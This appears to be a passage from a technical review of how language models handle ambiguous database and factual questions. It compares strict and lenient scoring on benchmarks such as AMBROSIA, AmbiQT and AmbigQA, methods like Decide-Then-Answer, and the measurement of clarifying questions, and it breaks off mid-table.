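At the other extreme, a reward can leave extra answers unpenalised throughout. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) had a model produce a set of K different answers and rewarded it according to how many were correct. If only one answer is valid, the model gets the full reward whenever any of its K answers is right. This suits a task where someone will check every answer, but it gives the model no reason to stop at one answer when a request is clear.

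Xu and colleagues propose a reward built on their matched requests, though they have not trained a model with it. An open request would earn credit only if the model returned both readings, and a specific request would lose credit for each added alternative. Because the matched requests differ in a single phrase, the model would have to learn how that phrase affects which readings are valid. A model that simply listed more readings, or fewer, for every request would do badly on one of the two kinds.

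### Whether extra readings are the safer error

Saparina and Lapata defend IntentRL's long lists by arguing that, in safety-critical uses, it is better to give too many plausible interpretations than to commit silently to one that may be wrong. Their reasoning is close to that in *Probing Ambiguity*, which is that users notice an extra interpretation more easily than a missing one. IntentRL's recall gives the argument some support, since the right answer was in the list for 90.9% of clear Abg-CoQA questions.

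The objection is that the user must then sort the list, and results on Abg-CoQA suggest how much sorting that involves. Its test set has 123 ambiguous questions and 932 clear ones. The published percentages imply that IntentRL gave a complete set for about 56 more ambiguous questions than the version trained on the original mix, and included the right answer for about 82 more clear ones. But it also added roughly a thousand wrong entries to its replies to clear questions. Someone who asked a clear question would usually have to work out which of two or more answers was right, and could pick wrongly. If most lists contain such entries, users may also stop reading past the first one, in which case a list helps them little more than a single answer.

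The argument also compares long lists only with silent guesses. A model could instead state its assumption, or decide whether a request is ambiguous before listing anything. Xu and colleagues tested the second idea with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. They took the prompts from *Disambiguate First Parse Later*, which make the model list readings for every request, and added a first step to check whether the request is ambiguous. On AMBROSIA, this raised precision on clear questions by 14.3 points and lowered the all-found score by only 1.1 points, which means that much of the over-listing was avoidable.

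Some of the conflict remains. A version of the same method that uses fewer resources raised precision by 19.2 points over the original prompts, but the share of ambiguous questions for which it found every reading was 8.3 points lower. For a medical or financial query, the missing readings might matter more than the clutter. Saparina and Lapata did not test how people use the lists, and they note that users' preferences may not match the automatic scores.

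## What strict and lenient scores have shown

Studies that report both strict and lenient scores on the same items have repeatedly found that a system can identify one valid reading of most ambiguous requests and still return the complete set for hardly any. In some of these studies, the system that leads on one score trails on the other.

### A two-stage method for database questions

The fullest comparison is in *Disambiguate First Parse Later*, where Saparina and Lapata tested DisambigParse, their two-stage method of listing readings and then writing queries. Llama 3.1 8B first lists readings unaided. Saparina and Lapata call these the default readings, because they tend to include the obvious ones and omit the rest. A second, fine-tuned copy of Llama then adds missing readings or marks the list as complete, but cannot remove any. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the parser, then writes the queries.

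To train the filling-in model, Saparina and Lapata needed incomplete lists and the readings missing from each. AmbiQT has reference queries but doesn't state the readings in words. One of its questions asks for the name of every singer, from a database with both an "artist_name" and a "performer_name" column. They had Llama reword such questions once for each synonym, and kept an example only if Qwen could write a correct query for both versions within five attempts, which left about 5,000 examples. To find the missing readings, they ran the queries for Llama's default readings and compared the results with the references. If the default list covered only the artist name, the filling-in model learned to add the performer name.

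The table gives the main results as percentages. All the training used questions like those in AmbiQT, so the AMBROSIA columns show whether each method carries over to new databases and new kinds of ambiguity.

| Method | AmbiQT, at-least-one | AmbiQT, all-found | AMBROSIA, at-least-one | AMBROSIA, all-found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for queries | 62.3 | 12.3 | 29.4 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tune to write queries | 82.1 | 63.2 | 38.0 | 0.4 |
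| Prompt for readings, then parse | 81.8 | 26.0 | 81.9 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tune to write readings, then parse | 87.4 | 61.2 | 62.6 | 0.3 |
| Default readings, filling in, then parse | 92.3 | 53.2 | 84.4 | 18.8 |

On AMBROSIA, prompting for readings gave an at-least-one score of 81.9% and an all-found score of 16.9%, so the system found some but not all of the readings for 65% of the questions. Adding the filling-in model raised the scores to 84.4% and 18.8%, which left the gap between them almost unchanged. On AmbiQT, the same addition roughly doubled the all-found score, from 26.0% to 53.2%, and narrowed the gap from 56 points to 39.

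The filling-in model was trained on duplicated columns and tables, which AmbiQT tests. Many of AMBROSIA's questions need a different kind of second reading, such as applying a budget to one genre instead of two. The strict scores show that most of the model's ability to complete a set did not carry over to AMBROSIA, although the lenient scores of 92.3% and 84.4% alone would suggest that the method carried over well.

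The model fine-tuned to write readings is a more extreme case. On AMBROSIA, it found at least one reading for 62.6% of the questions but every reading for only 0.3%.

### Three reversals of ranking

On AmbiQT, the model fine-tuned to write queries directly has the higher all-found score (63.2% against 53.2%), while the full two-stage method has the higher at-least-one score (92.3% against 82.1%). Every AmbiQT question has two valid readings, so these figures determine how often each system found neither, one or both:

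| System | Neither | Exactly one | Both | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to write queries | 17.9 | 18.9 | 63.2 | 72.7 |
| Two-stage method | 7.7 | 39.1 | 53.2 | 72.8 |

The two systems found almost the same number of readings, although either score alone would have made one system look clearly better. The fine-tuned model tended to get both readings or neither, perhaps because it had learned to write the queries as a pair. The two-stage method writes each query separately, so one can fail while the other succeeds. If a user is equally likely to mean either reading, both systems include the intended answer about 73% of the time.

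The best model for producing the first list also depends on which score is used. Without the filling-in step, Google's Gemma 2 9B had a higher at-least-one score on AmbiQT than Qwen2.5 7B (77.3% against 65.0%) but a lower all-found score (17.3% against 25.9%).

The second reversal comes from AMBROSIA. Saparina and Lapata divided its questions again, training on 80% of them and testing on 131 ambiguous questions about unseen databases. A model fine-tuned to write queries scored 77.1% on at-least-one and 66.4% on all-found. The two-stage method scored higher on at-least-one (87.8%) but lower on all-found (30.5%).

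This time the fine-tuned model found more readings overall. Its recall, averaged over questions, was at least as high as its all-found score of 66.4%, while the two-stage method's recall was 59.7%. The two-stage method still had the higher at-least-one score, but it led by only 14 questions and trailed by 47 on all-found.

When Saparina and Lapata inspected the two-stage method's output, they found that the parser had turned some correct readings into wrong queries. Unlike the fine-tuned model, the parser had not been trained on AMBROSIA and so had no chance to learn its conventions. The fine-tuned model lost this advantage on AmbiQT, which neither system had trained on for this test. It found both readings for 10.2% of questions, compared with 30.0% for the two-stage method.

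In the third reversal, the parser scored higher on the lenient measure with incomplete lists of readings generated by models than with AMBROSIA's own human-written readings, which should be the best possible list. It scored 84.4% on at-least-one and 18.8% on all-found with the generated readings, compared with 75.2% and 49.0% with the human-written ones.

### How extra attempts raise the lenient score

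This is probably because the generated lists gave the parser more attempts. A generated list may word the same reading several ways, while a human-written list has two or three readings, each worded once. On the 131 re-split questions, the two-stage method's precision was only 26.3%, according to Saparina and Lapata's later paper on IntentRL. With a recall of 59.7% and an average of 2.3 references, that precision implies roughly five queries per question.

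Suppose the parser writes the right query for 60% of the readings it receives, and its attempts are independent. If a person lists two readings, the parser gets one attempt at each. The chance that at least one query is right is 1 − 0.4² = 84%, and the chance that both are right is 0.6² = 36%. Now suppose a model words one reading four ways and misses the other. The chance of at least one right query rises to 1 − 0.4⁴ = 97%, but the chance of getting both readings right is zero.

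The actual benefit is smaller because real attempts are not independent. A parser that misinterprets a table will probably fail on every wording. Any benefit from rewording a single reading raises only the at-least-one score. Repetition raises the all-found score only if the list already covers every reading and the parser fails on its first attempt at one of them. Saparina and Lapata note that duplicates can make the system more robust for this reason.

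On AMBROSIA's clear questions, the two-stage method returned the right query 77.9% of the time, compared with 35.9% for a prompt that asks for queries directly. Saparina and Lapata did not penalise additional queries in this test, so the improvement probably reflects both more attempts and better understanding of the questions, and the score does not separate the two effects.

A weaker parser lowers the strict score by a larger proportion than the lenient score. Replacing the 32-billion-parameter Qwen with its 7-billion-parameter version lowered the at-least-one score on AMBROSIA from 84.4% to 72.2%, or by about one seventh. The all-found score fell from 18.8% to 10.9%, or by more than two fifths, because a complete set needs several correct queries.

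### Factual questions with several answers

For general-knowledge questions, Su and Cardie report a strict and a lenient score for ten models on 575 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. The benchmark rewrites each question once per reading, about 4.3 times on average. Su and Cardie ran every test twice, first from the model's memory alone and then with Wikipedia passages retrieved for the original question. The results, in percent, are:

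| Model | Strict | Lenient | Strict, with passages | Lenient, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.4 | 63.5 | 24.7 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 20.2 | 64.2 | 23.8 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4 | 20.2 | 65.9 | 20.7 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6 | 64.9 | 22.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.9 | 58.6 | 13.7 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.8 | 54.3 | 15.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.1 | 55.1 | 15.7 | 64.0 |
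| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.8 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.1 | 46.6 | 13.4 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3 | 32.2 | 9.4 | 59.8 |

These columns measure something different from all-found and at-least-one scores, though they look similar. For the strict score, Su and Cardie asked each rewritten question separately and passed the model if it answered all of them correctly, so the model never had to identify the ambiguity or produce an interpretation itself.

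The paper defines the lenient score in two different ways. In the results table's caption, a model passes if it answers any of the rewritten questions correctly. In the appendix, the model receives the original ambiguous question and passes if its answer matches the reference answer for any reading.

The figures fit the appendix better. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the retrieved passages, its lenient score rose by 6.6 points, and its ordinary accuracy on the original ambiguous questions rose by a similar 6.4. Its accuracy on the rewritten questions fell by 0.3 points. A lenient score based on those questions would be unlikely to rise so much while accuracy on them fell.

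If the appendix is right, the two scores come from different tasks. The strict score depends on how many related facts a model can supply, and the lenient score on whether its single answer to a vague question fits some reading. GPT-4.1's scores of 21.4% and 63.5% therefore do not mean that it gave some but not all readings for 42% of the questions. A model could even pass the strict test and fail the lenient one on the same question, by answering all the rewritten questions correctly but answering the original with something outside the reference set.

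GPT-4.1 answered 55.0% of the individual rewritten questions correctly, far above its strict score of 21.4%. A model that had to find the readings itself as well as answer them would probably have an even lower all-found score.

Retrieval makes the models look much more alike on the lenient score. Lenient scores range from 32.2% to 65.9% without passages and from 59.1% to 71.5% with them. With passages, Qwen2.5-14B's lenient score is within half a point of GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o's strict score is still 10 points higher. A passage that answers one reading is often enough for a lenient pass, even if the model has little information about the others.

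The newest of the ten models, the GPT-4.1 family, dates from April 2025, so the table is poor evidence of what current models know. The small differences at the top of the table also mean little, because each of those scores has a standard error of about two points.

### Earlier results

When Saparina and Lapata introduced *AMBROSIA* in 2024, none of the six models they tested found every reading for more than 1.9% of the ambiguous questions, although the prompt asked for all of them. The best model, Llama3-70B, had a recall of 30.7% on ambiguous questions and 64.5% on clear ones. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised GPT-4o's strict score from 0.4% to 4.5%.

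The paper does not give at-least-one scores, but its results by type of ambiguity are enough to calculate some. Scope and attachment questions always have two readings, so the at-least-one score is twice the recall minus the all-found score. On scope questions, Llama3-70B's recall was 41.5% and its all-found score was 2.9%, which gives an at-least-one score of 80.1%. On attachment questions, its recall was 12.7% and its all-found score was 0.3%, which gives an at-least-one score of 25.1%.

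The strict scores for the two types are almost equally poor, but the lenient scores show that the model usually answered only one reading of a scope question and neither reading of an attachment question. It also had trouble with the SQL itself on attachment questions, writing the right query for only 24.0% of the clear versions.

Scores on AmbiEnt, a 2023 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, drop even more sharply under strict scoring. One of its sentences is "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car", which can mean that the speaker is worried this happened or is sorry to report that it did. For each reading of an ambiguous sentence, a model judged whether four statements were true: that the sentence may mean this, does not necessarily mean this, cannot mean this, and can only mean this. The first two are true and the last two are false.

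GPT-4 judged 63.0% of the individual statements correctly, against 50% for guessing. It judged all four statements correctly for only 2.5% of readings, below the 6.25% expected from guessing. The 63.0% is an average with partial credit, not an at-least-one score, but comparing it with the 2.5% still contrasts a lenient score with a strict one.

A result below chance makes sense if the model ignores ambiguity and assumes that each sentence has only one meaning. If it takes the reading in question to be that meaning, it will correctly accept "may mean" and reject "cannot mean", but get the other two statements wrong. If it doesn't, it will get only the other two right. Either way, it scores 50% on individual statements and zero on complete groups of four. GPT-4's answers were also often contradictory. For 76% of the pairs of readings of one sentence, it accepted that the sentence could mean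 either, that it could only mean the first, and that it could only mean the second.

Liu and colleagues also found that the ranking reversed depending on the score for small models trained to predict how one sentence relates to another. The correct answer was a set of up to three labels, one for each relation that holds under some reading. A model that judged each label separately had the higher F1 (72.5% against 70.7%), while a model that chose among the seven possible sets had the higher set-equality score (43.6% against 35.1%). As on AmbiQT, the system trained to produce whole sets did better when partly correct sets earned no credit.

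### Newer results

Models have improved a great deal on AMBROSIA. When Xu and colleagues used the original 2024 prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned every reading for 26 of 90 ambiguous questions (29%) and GPT-6 Sol for 18 (20%). With the two-stage prompts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 30 (33%) and GPT-6 Sol for 54 (60%). IntentRL, which was trained on AMBROSIA, reached 74.1% on its 131 test questions.

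*Probing Ambiguity* is the rare study that adds set equality to the two usual scores. It compares IntentRL with AIR, the system that looks for an alternative to its own first reading, and with a plain prompt for several queries. AIR and the plain prompt both used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scores cover 440 AMBROSIA questions:

| System | At-least-one | All-found | Set equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 79.7 | 59.0 | Not given |
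| AIR | 88.0 | 75.8 | 49.1 |
| IntentRL | 88.6 | 82.3 | 20.2 |

AIR and IntentRL score almost the same on the lenient measure. IntentRL leads by 6.5 points on all-found, while AIR leads by 29 points on set equality. AIR leads on set equality because IntentRL returned extra entries more often. IntentRL gave more distinct results than the references on 76% of the questions, compared with 33% for AIR. In this test IntentRL wrote five queries for every question, whether or not it was ambiguous, so its set-equality score may partly reflect how the test was run.

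The gaps between the first two columns look small because only the 131 ambiguous questions among the 440 can contribute to them. AIR's gap of 12.2 points is about 54 questions, which means AIR found some but not all of the readings for 41% of the ambiguous questions. The same calculation gives 21% for IntentRL and 69% for the plain prompt. Averaging over clear and ambiguous questions can therefore hide most of the difference between strict and lenient scores.

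In a second test, the systems saw only the layout of the database, not the stored data. IntentRL found every interpretation less often (its all-found score fell from 82.3% to 66.4%), but slightly more of its lists were complete with no extras (its set-equality score rose from 20.2% to 23.2%). AIR's all-found score fell to 70.1% and its set-equality score to 46.4%, both higher than IntentRL's.

On AmbiQT, IntentRL and AIR again have nearly the same at-least-one score, 86.6% and 86.2%, but their all-found scores are 52.5% and 43.9%. The two-stage method reached an all-found score of 53.2% in 2025, but it had been trained on the kind of question AmbiQT contains. Neither newer system had that training, and IntentRL still came close to the older score.

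Newer work on general-knowledge questions seldom reports strict and lenient scores together. Zhang and colleagues give F1 and recall for AmbigQA. Among their 3-billion-parameter search systems, Search-R1 had higher recall than IRCoT with one run each (40.3% to 39.9%), but IRCoT had higher recall with three runs each (48.7% to 42.8%). *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous questions that need several steps of reasoning, scores ten models by precision, recall and set equality, but gives no at-least-one score.

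Dutta and colleagues test recent models on AmbigQA and AMBROSIA in conversations where a simulated user has one reading in mind. They hold a separate conversation for each reading and average the accuracy. A model could do well in every conversation without ever listing the readings, so the results cannot be compared with strict or lenient scores.

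## Finding out why an interpretation was missed

A list that omits a valid interpretation for any reason fails the all-found test. The model may have failed to identify the interpretation, identified it but left it out, or answered it incorrectly, so that nothing in the list matches the reference. It also may not have been asked for more than one interpretation. The scores described so far cannot separate these causes because the number of matches, m, is the same in every case. An incorrect answer does add an entry to the list, but so does an invented interpretation, so the list's length cannot identify the cause either.

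The right fix depends on why the model missed an interpretation. A model that writes the wrong SQL needs to get better at SQL, while one that can answer the request under that interpretation but doesn't mention it may only need different instructions.

There is some evidence for each cause. Tang and colleagues point out that a model may have information about only the 2016 film of *The Jungle Book* and not the older one, perhaps because of its size or training data. If asked who voiced the snake, it can then only answer Scarlett Johansson, even when told to list every reading. Su and Cardie found that models can detect ambiguity to some extent when asked to analyse a question, but seldom show this ability when asked to answer it. Giving the models retrieved passages made them even less likely to respond that more information was needed.

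Saparina and Lapata found that the models they compared missed interpretations for more than one reason. On conversational questions, the Qwen3 Thinking models, which they prompted but did not train, often kept returning to one interpretation without considering others. On database questions, IntentRL sometimes stated a correct interpretation and then wrote a query that did not follow it. It also wrote some queries that could not run, with an SQL comment noting that a column did not exist. Poor SQL can be a large part of the problem, since a parser given AMBROSIA's own written interpretations produced a complete set of queries for only 49.0% of questions.

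### Three versions of one request

Xu and colleagues designed SpecBridge to separate failures to compute an interpretation from failures to report it. Each test has three requests that differ in a single phrase. One asks for interpretation A, one asks for B, and one leaves the choice open. If a model answers both specific requests correctly but returns only A for the open request, it did not omit B because it was unable to write the query.

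One test uses the request for the "average rental price per day" of films. The request for interpretation A specifies the average of each film's daily price, which was $2.00 in the earlier two-film example. The request for interpretation B specifies the average price divided by the average rental period, giving $1.50 in the same example.

In the real database, which describes a film-rental business, the two formulas give different figures for every film rating. All four models in the study computed A when given the open request. The responses from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also mentioned that there was a choice, but only Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the query for B. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Sol returned A without comment. On an all-found score, the three models that omitted B fail this request equally, although GPT-6 Luna's response warned the user about the choice.

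All three requests come with the same prompt. It instructs the model to state any important assumption the request leaves unsettled, and to write SQL for any other interpretation the request supports. The model therefore cannot have missed an interpretation because it wasn't told to include alternatives. It may return one main query and two alternatives. A program runs the queries, and a judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, decides whether the model's explanation states that the request leaves the choice open.

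The results come from 204 sets that two of the researchers had checked by hand. In 61 of them, the choice is whether to average individual rows or group averages. Another 47 concern whether to count rows or distinct things, 42 concern whether a cutoff includes the cutoff value, 29 concern missing values, and 24 concern ties. The remaining set concerns the meaning of "without".

### What the four models left out

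The models answered 80% to 98% of the specific requests correctly. On the open request, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both readings for 58% of the sets where it could compute both, compared with 48% for GPT-6 Sol, 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15% for GPT-6 Luna. When a model missed a reading, it could compute that reading on request in 72% to 94% of cases, depending on the model, so weak SQL explains at most 28% of any model's misses.

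The models named the choice in 38% to 70% of all the open requests. In 10% to 65% of the sets where a model named the choice and could compute both readings, depending on the model, it still gave only one query. GPT-6 Luna did this most often. A user who gets such an answer knows to ask again but needs another turn to do it.

Xu and colleagues classify all the computable misses as failures to report and conclude that the models "already hold the other interpretation". The test does not quite establish this, because a request for B describes B. A correct answer shows that the model can compute that reading once someone has pointed it out, but not that it would have identified B unprompted. If the explanation names the choice, the model has evidently identified it. If the model returns A without mentioning the choice, it may have identified B and left it out, or never identified it. This outcome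 was the most common for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna and the second most common for the other two models, so the cause of many misses is still unknown.

The responses to specific requests show that these models did not offer alternatives indiscriminately. When the wording settled the choice, no model returned the other reading, and none called the choice open in more than one of 204 responses. In 4 to 20 of the 204 responses, each model did add alternatives about something else, which a user would still have to read.

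### Choices that the wording hides

Some choices were much harder to notice than others. Of the sets it could compute, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both readings for 68% of those about averaging, 43% of those about counting and one of the 22 about ties. No other model returned both readings for more than one tie set.

One tie request is for the top ten telescopes by share of detected signals. So many telescopes tie for tenth place that including them all gives 51 rows. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the choice of whether to include them all but gave only one version of the list, and GPT-6 Sol gave one version without mentioning the choice. "Top ten" sounds complete, and the question of where to cut the list comes up only when someone writes the query.

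The cutoff requests were much easier. Of the 42, 40 give a value "as the cutoff" or "threshold" without saying whether a value equal to it counts, which strongly suggests both readings. The four models together gave both readings in 115 of the 159 cases where the model could compute them. These sets raise the overall averages, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5, which returned both readings for 33 of the 42 computable sets about filters (79%), compared with 31% overall. Nearly all of those filter sets were cutoffs.

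When a model gave only one reading of a tie or counting request, it usually chose the one preferred in BIRD and Spider, such as returning exactly ten rows. Across the four models, the main answer followed the preferred reading in 76% to 91% of the cases where it matched either reading. That reading also has simpler SQL, so the reason could be habit or simplicity. On BIRD's own tie and counting questions, the models tended to choose the other reading, so a user can't rely on a general rule to tell which reading an answer follows when the answer doesn't state it.

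### Five samples against one explained answer

Running the model several times is another way to look for a missing reading. Xu and colleagues drew 55 sets at random and took five samples per open request, using a prompt that asked only for SQL. No model's five samples contained both readings in more than 14 sets. With the prompt that asked for an explanation and alternatives, a single response from Claude Sonnet 5.5 contained both readings in 34 sets.

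If a model chose each reading half the time, 94% of sets of five independent samples would include both, since the chance of five identical choices is 2 × 0.5⁵. Both readings appeared in 14 of 55 sets, or 25%, which is roughly what would happen if the model chose its preferred reading 19 times in 20. Preferences will vary between requests, but they have to be about that strong on average. The samples are therefore weak evidence of whether a model could produce the other reading.

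The comparison changed both the prompt and the number of runs, so it mainly shows the value of asking for alternatives. Repeating runs also helped when the model was asked for alternatives every time. On 111 of the request sets, pooling three runs with the AMBROSIA prompt, in which a model is asked to write a query for each reading, raised the number of complete answers from 64 to 72 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 47 to 60 for GPT-6 Sol.

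### The same comparison on AMBROSIA

AMBROSIA's clear questions allow the same comparison for ambiguities of wording. Xu and colleagues gave each of the four models 120 ambiguous questions and their clear versions. From the clear versions, the models could compute 49% to 66% of the readings they had missed on the ambiguous questions. When a model answered every clear version of a question correctly, it still returned all the readings of the ambiguous version only 12% to 28% of the time.

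Failures to compute are more common on AMBROSIA than in the SpecBridge sets, accounting for between a third and a half of the missed readings. In a later test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol also had trouble with clear AMBROSIA questions, each giving a correct main query for only 39 of 60. Execution match may have rejected some of the other queries only because they included an extra column. A low all-found score on AMBROSIA should therefore not be attributed entirely to unreported readings, even for 2026 models.

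### Deciding first, then answering each reading

If a model can compute most of the interpretations it omits, changing the procedure may recover them without a stronger model. Xu and colleagues tested a method called Decide-Then-Answer. In the first call, the model lists the request's interpretations, writing each one as a complete request. If it lists only one, it answers that one in a second call. Otherwise, it answers each interpretation, up to four, in a separate call. A program then runs the queries, drops any that fail and merges identical results.

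For the film request, the first call lists the two ways of averaging. The user then sees the answer to A, a note that the request is ambiguous about how to average, and the figures for B.

The researchers compared this method with five others on 90 ambiguous and 60 clear AMBROSIA questions, and on 111 of their own sets. "Single answer" keeps only the main query from the AMBROSIA prompt, to imitate commercial assistants that return one query and state how they interpreted the question. "List, then parse" uses the prompts from *Disambiguate First Parse Later*. Decide-Then-Search adds a first decision step to those prompts. In the table, the "complete" columns count the open requests for which a method returned every reading, and precision is a percentage measured on clear or specific requests.

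| Model and method | AMBROSIA, complete (of 90) | AMBROSIA, precision | Request sets, complete (of 111) | Request sets, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | | | | |
| Single answer | 9 | 65.0 | 0 | 98.2 |
| AMBROSIA prompt | 26 | 49.1 | 64 | 94.6 |
| Three runs of that prompt | 31 | 49.0 | 72 | 92.0 |
| List, then parse | 30 | 47.1 | 10 | 18.6 |
| Decide-Then-Answer | 32 | 62.6 | 78 | 96.1 |
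| Decide-Then-Search | 37 | 54.0 | 79 | 89.2 |
| **GPT-6 Sol** | | | | |
| Single answer | 8 | 65.0 | 0 | 82.9 |
| AMBROSIA prompt | 18 | 61.4 | 47 | 83.3 |
| Three runs of that prompt | 24 | 58.8 | 60 | 82.6 |
| List, then parse | 54 | 43.7 | 35 | 67.3 |
| Decide-Then-Answer | 37 | 66.7 | 62 | 93.7 |
| Decide-Then-Search | 45 | 65.4 | 68 | 91.5 |

By the counts in the table, Decide-Then-Answer returned every reading for 13.9 percentage points more of the AMBROSIA questions than one run of the AMBROSIA prompt did, and for 13.1 points more of the request sets. Xu and colleagues emphasise its larger gains over a single answer. Taking the two models together, these were 28.9 points on AMBROSIA and 63.1 on the request sets, with no measurable loss of precision. But a single query can hardly ever contain two readings, so almost any list would beat it on this score.

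Three runs of the AMBROSIA prompt are a closer match in number of calls, because Decide-Then-Answer averages 2.5 to 3.1 calls per request. Against this baseline, its gain in complete answers shrinks to 7.8 points on AMBROSIA and 3.6 on the request sets. Its advantage in precision is clearer, at 4 to 14 points across both models and both kinds of data. Precision stays high because the model finds no open choice in 86% to 90% of the specific requests during the first call, and gives these one answer.

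The method could be more precise simply because it returns fewer queries. To check this, the researchers cut the output of "list, then parse" to the number of readings that the first call had listed for each question. This trimmed version found every reading for a larger share of the ambiguous questions, by 7.6 points, than a version that spread the same number of queries across questions at random. The first call therefore identifies which questions need several answers. Decide-Then-Answer still gave complete answers 15.0 points more often than the trimmed version, and its precision was at least as high.

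When asked directly in the first call what a request could mean, a model often lists a reading that it would otherwise leave out, so it can think of that reading with the right prompt. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 still gave an incomplete answer for 33 of the 111 request sets, and GPT-6 Sol for 49. They presumably failed to notice some of the missing readings even when asked.

### Readings lost in rewriting

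"List, then parse" did very badly on the request sets. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave only 10 complete answers, and its precision on specific requests fell to 18.6%, although it answered almost all of the same requests correctly when it wrote a single query. The prompts make the model restate each reading as a short question before writing any SQL, and the restatement can leave out part of a long request.

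A separate experiment on 363 interpretations measured this loss across all four models. When the researchers added one sentence describing the intended reading to the unchanged open request, the models computed 80.7% of the interpretations correctly, about as many as with the original specific requests. When a model rewrote the request with the prompt from *Disambiguate First Parse Later*, the figure was 8.5 percentage points lower. The judge found that the rewrite had lost the choice itself in only 12% of the resulting errors. It had usually dropped or changed something else, such as a formula, an output column or a join between tables.

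A model can therefore identify a reading and state it recognisably, but still fail to produce the right SQL for it because its restatement is incomplete. Testing the parser only on that restatement would make the failure look like a weakness in writing SQL. Giving the parser the original request plus a clause specifying the chosen reading would show whether the restatement caused the failure.

### A single query credited with every reading

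In the single-answer rows, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gets credit for a complete set on nine AMBROSIA questions and GPT-6 Sol on eight, even though one query cannot answer two readings that return different results. On the request sets, both models score zero, as expected.

Xu and colleagues do not explain these credits, but the method of comparing results is a likely cause. In *AMBROSIA*, Saparina and Lapata turn each query's output into a set of values so that differences in layout do not count as errors. This also discards the information about which values share a row. Suppose one reference query pairs Anna with Rome and Ben with Oslo, while another pairs Anna with Oslo and Ben with Rome. Both tables contain the same four values, so a query that returns either table would match both references.

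This explanation is unconfirmed, because Xu and colleagues do not say whether they used that comparison for AMBROSIA. Saparina and Lapata also report that false matches are rare on their databases, but these credits affect about one question in ten. A rule that ignores extra columns could have the same effect. A query that returned both the bank and its branch would then match all three readings (the bank, the branch, and both).

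Whatever the cause, the other AMBROSIA counts in the table may include the same credits. Up to 9 of the 32 complete answers from Decide-Then-Answer with Claude Sonnet 5.5 could be due to them. The difference between two methods is less affected if both receive these credits on the same questions. A scorer can avoid the problem by first comparing the reference queries' results with each other, using the same comparison it will use for the model's output, and merging or removing any queries that match. *Probing Ambiguity* describes a similar check in the AIR system, which discards an interpretation if its result is the same as another's.

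### How far the test can be trusted

Claude models wrote the SpecBridge requests and judged the explanations, which could have favoured the Claude models under test. Xu and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol rewrite the open requests of 60 random sets, and no model's rate of returning both readings changed significantly. When allowed to explore the database first, GPT-6 Sol also answered 395 of the 408 specific requests correctly, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 396. Sixty sets are too few to rule out a small bias, but a bias favouring one model family would not explain why all four models omitted readings they could compute.

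The manual review does not explain the result either. The models returned both readings in 11% to 48% of the sets they could compute before the review, and in 15% to 58% after it. Asking for an explanation also did not make the models much worse at SQL, since it changed the number of correct answers to specific requests by at most nine out of 204.

These checks cannot remove the limits of the narrow reference sets. Each request has only one open choice, so the results don't show what happens when two choices interact. If a third reading is valid, a model can pass without returning it, so the true share of complete answers may be lower than the reported one. The sets also leave out requests where it is unclear which column a word refers to. AMBROSIA's vague questions show a similar pattern for this kind of ambiguity, and models could compute 48% to 56% of the readings they missed.

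## Comparing a list of interpretations with a clarifying question

A model might respond to the hotel request by asking "Do you mean stars or guest reviews?" This may be a good reply, but it contains no query, so the predicted set P is empty. Every set score is zero, as long as the scorer gives an empty list a precision of zero. A refusal or a pointless question would get the same scores. The hotel question names two valid readings, but it earns no credit for them because the benchmarks match answers.

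A researcher can get around this by simulating one user for each valid reading, letting the model ask each user its question, and pooling the final answers into P. The set scores can then be used again, but they depend on the simulated users as well as the model, and they don't account for how long each conversation took.

### What to measure when a model asks

A test of clarifying questions needs to measure whether the model asks at the right times, whether its question distinguishes between the valid interpretations, whether it then completes the task, and how many turns this takes.

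Scoring whether a model asks clarifying questions at the right times requires two rates: how often it asks when a request is ambiguous, and how often it asks when a request is clear. A model that always asks has a perfect rate on ambiguous requests, so the rate on clear requests is needed to detect unnecessary questions, just as precision on control requests is needed to detect unnecessary interpretations in a list.

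Clarifying questions differ in how well they separate the readings. For the hotel request, a "yes" to "Do you mean the official star rating?" identifies the reading, but a "no" leaves two. If the three readings are equally likely, the uncertainty before the question is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. This question has a two-thirds chance of leaving one bit, so it removes 0.92 bits on average. Asking "Stars, guest reviews, or both together?" removes all 1.58 bits. This average reduction is called *information gain*, and Saparina and Lapata cite work by Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) that uses it to define informative questions.

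The calculation assumes that the user can answer the clarifying question. Saparina and Lapata point out that someone who asks which other state ruled Silesia may not have seen the passage and may not know which century to specify.

The model can also fail after asking a good question and getting a clear reply, because rewriting a request can lose part of it. On 85 BIRD questions, Xu and colleagues had a simulated user resolve the ambiguity in one sentence. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol gave the right answer 58.2% of the time when the researchers added that sentence to the question, but 47.6% of the time when the model first condensed the exchange into one new question, as some existing systems do.

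### How often models ask without being told to

Su and Cardie tested whether ten models recognize ambiguous questions and whether they ask for clarification, using 575 ambiguous and 425 clear questions from AmbigQA. In one test, they asked each model whether a question was ambiguous. In another, they had the model answer the question, and a judge model recorded whether the reply asked for clarification. The table gives the results, in percent, for six of the models without retrieved passages.

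| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Asked, ambiguous questions | Asked, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
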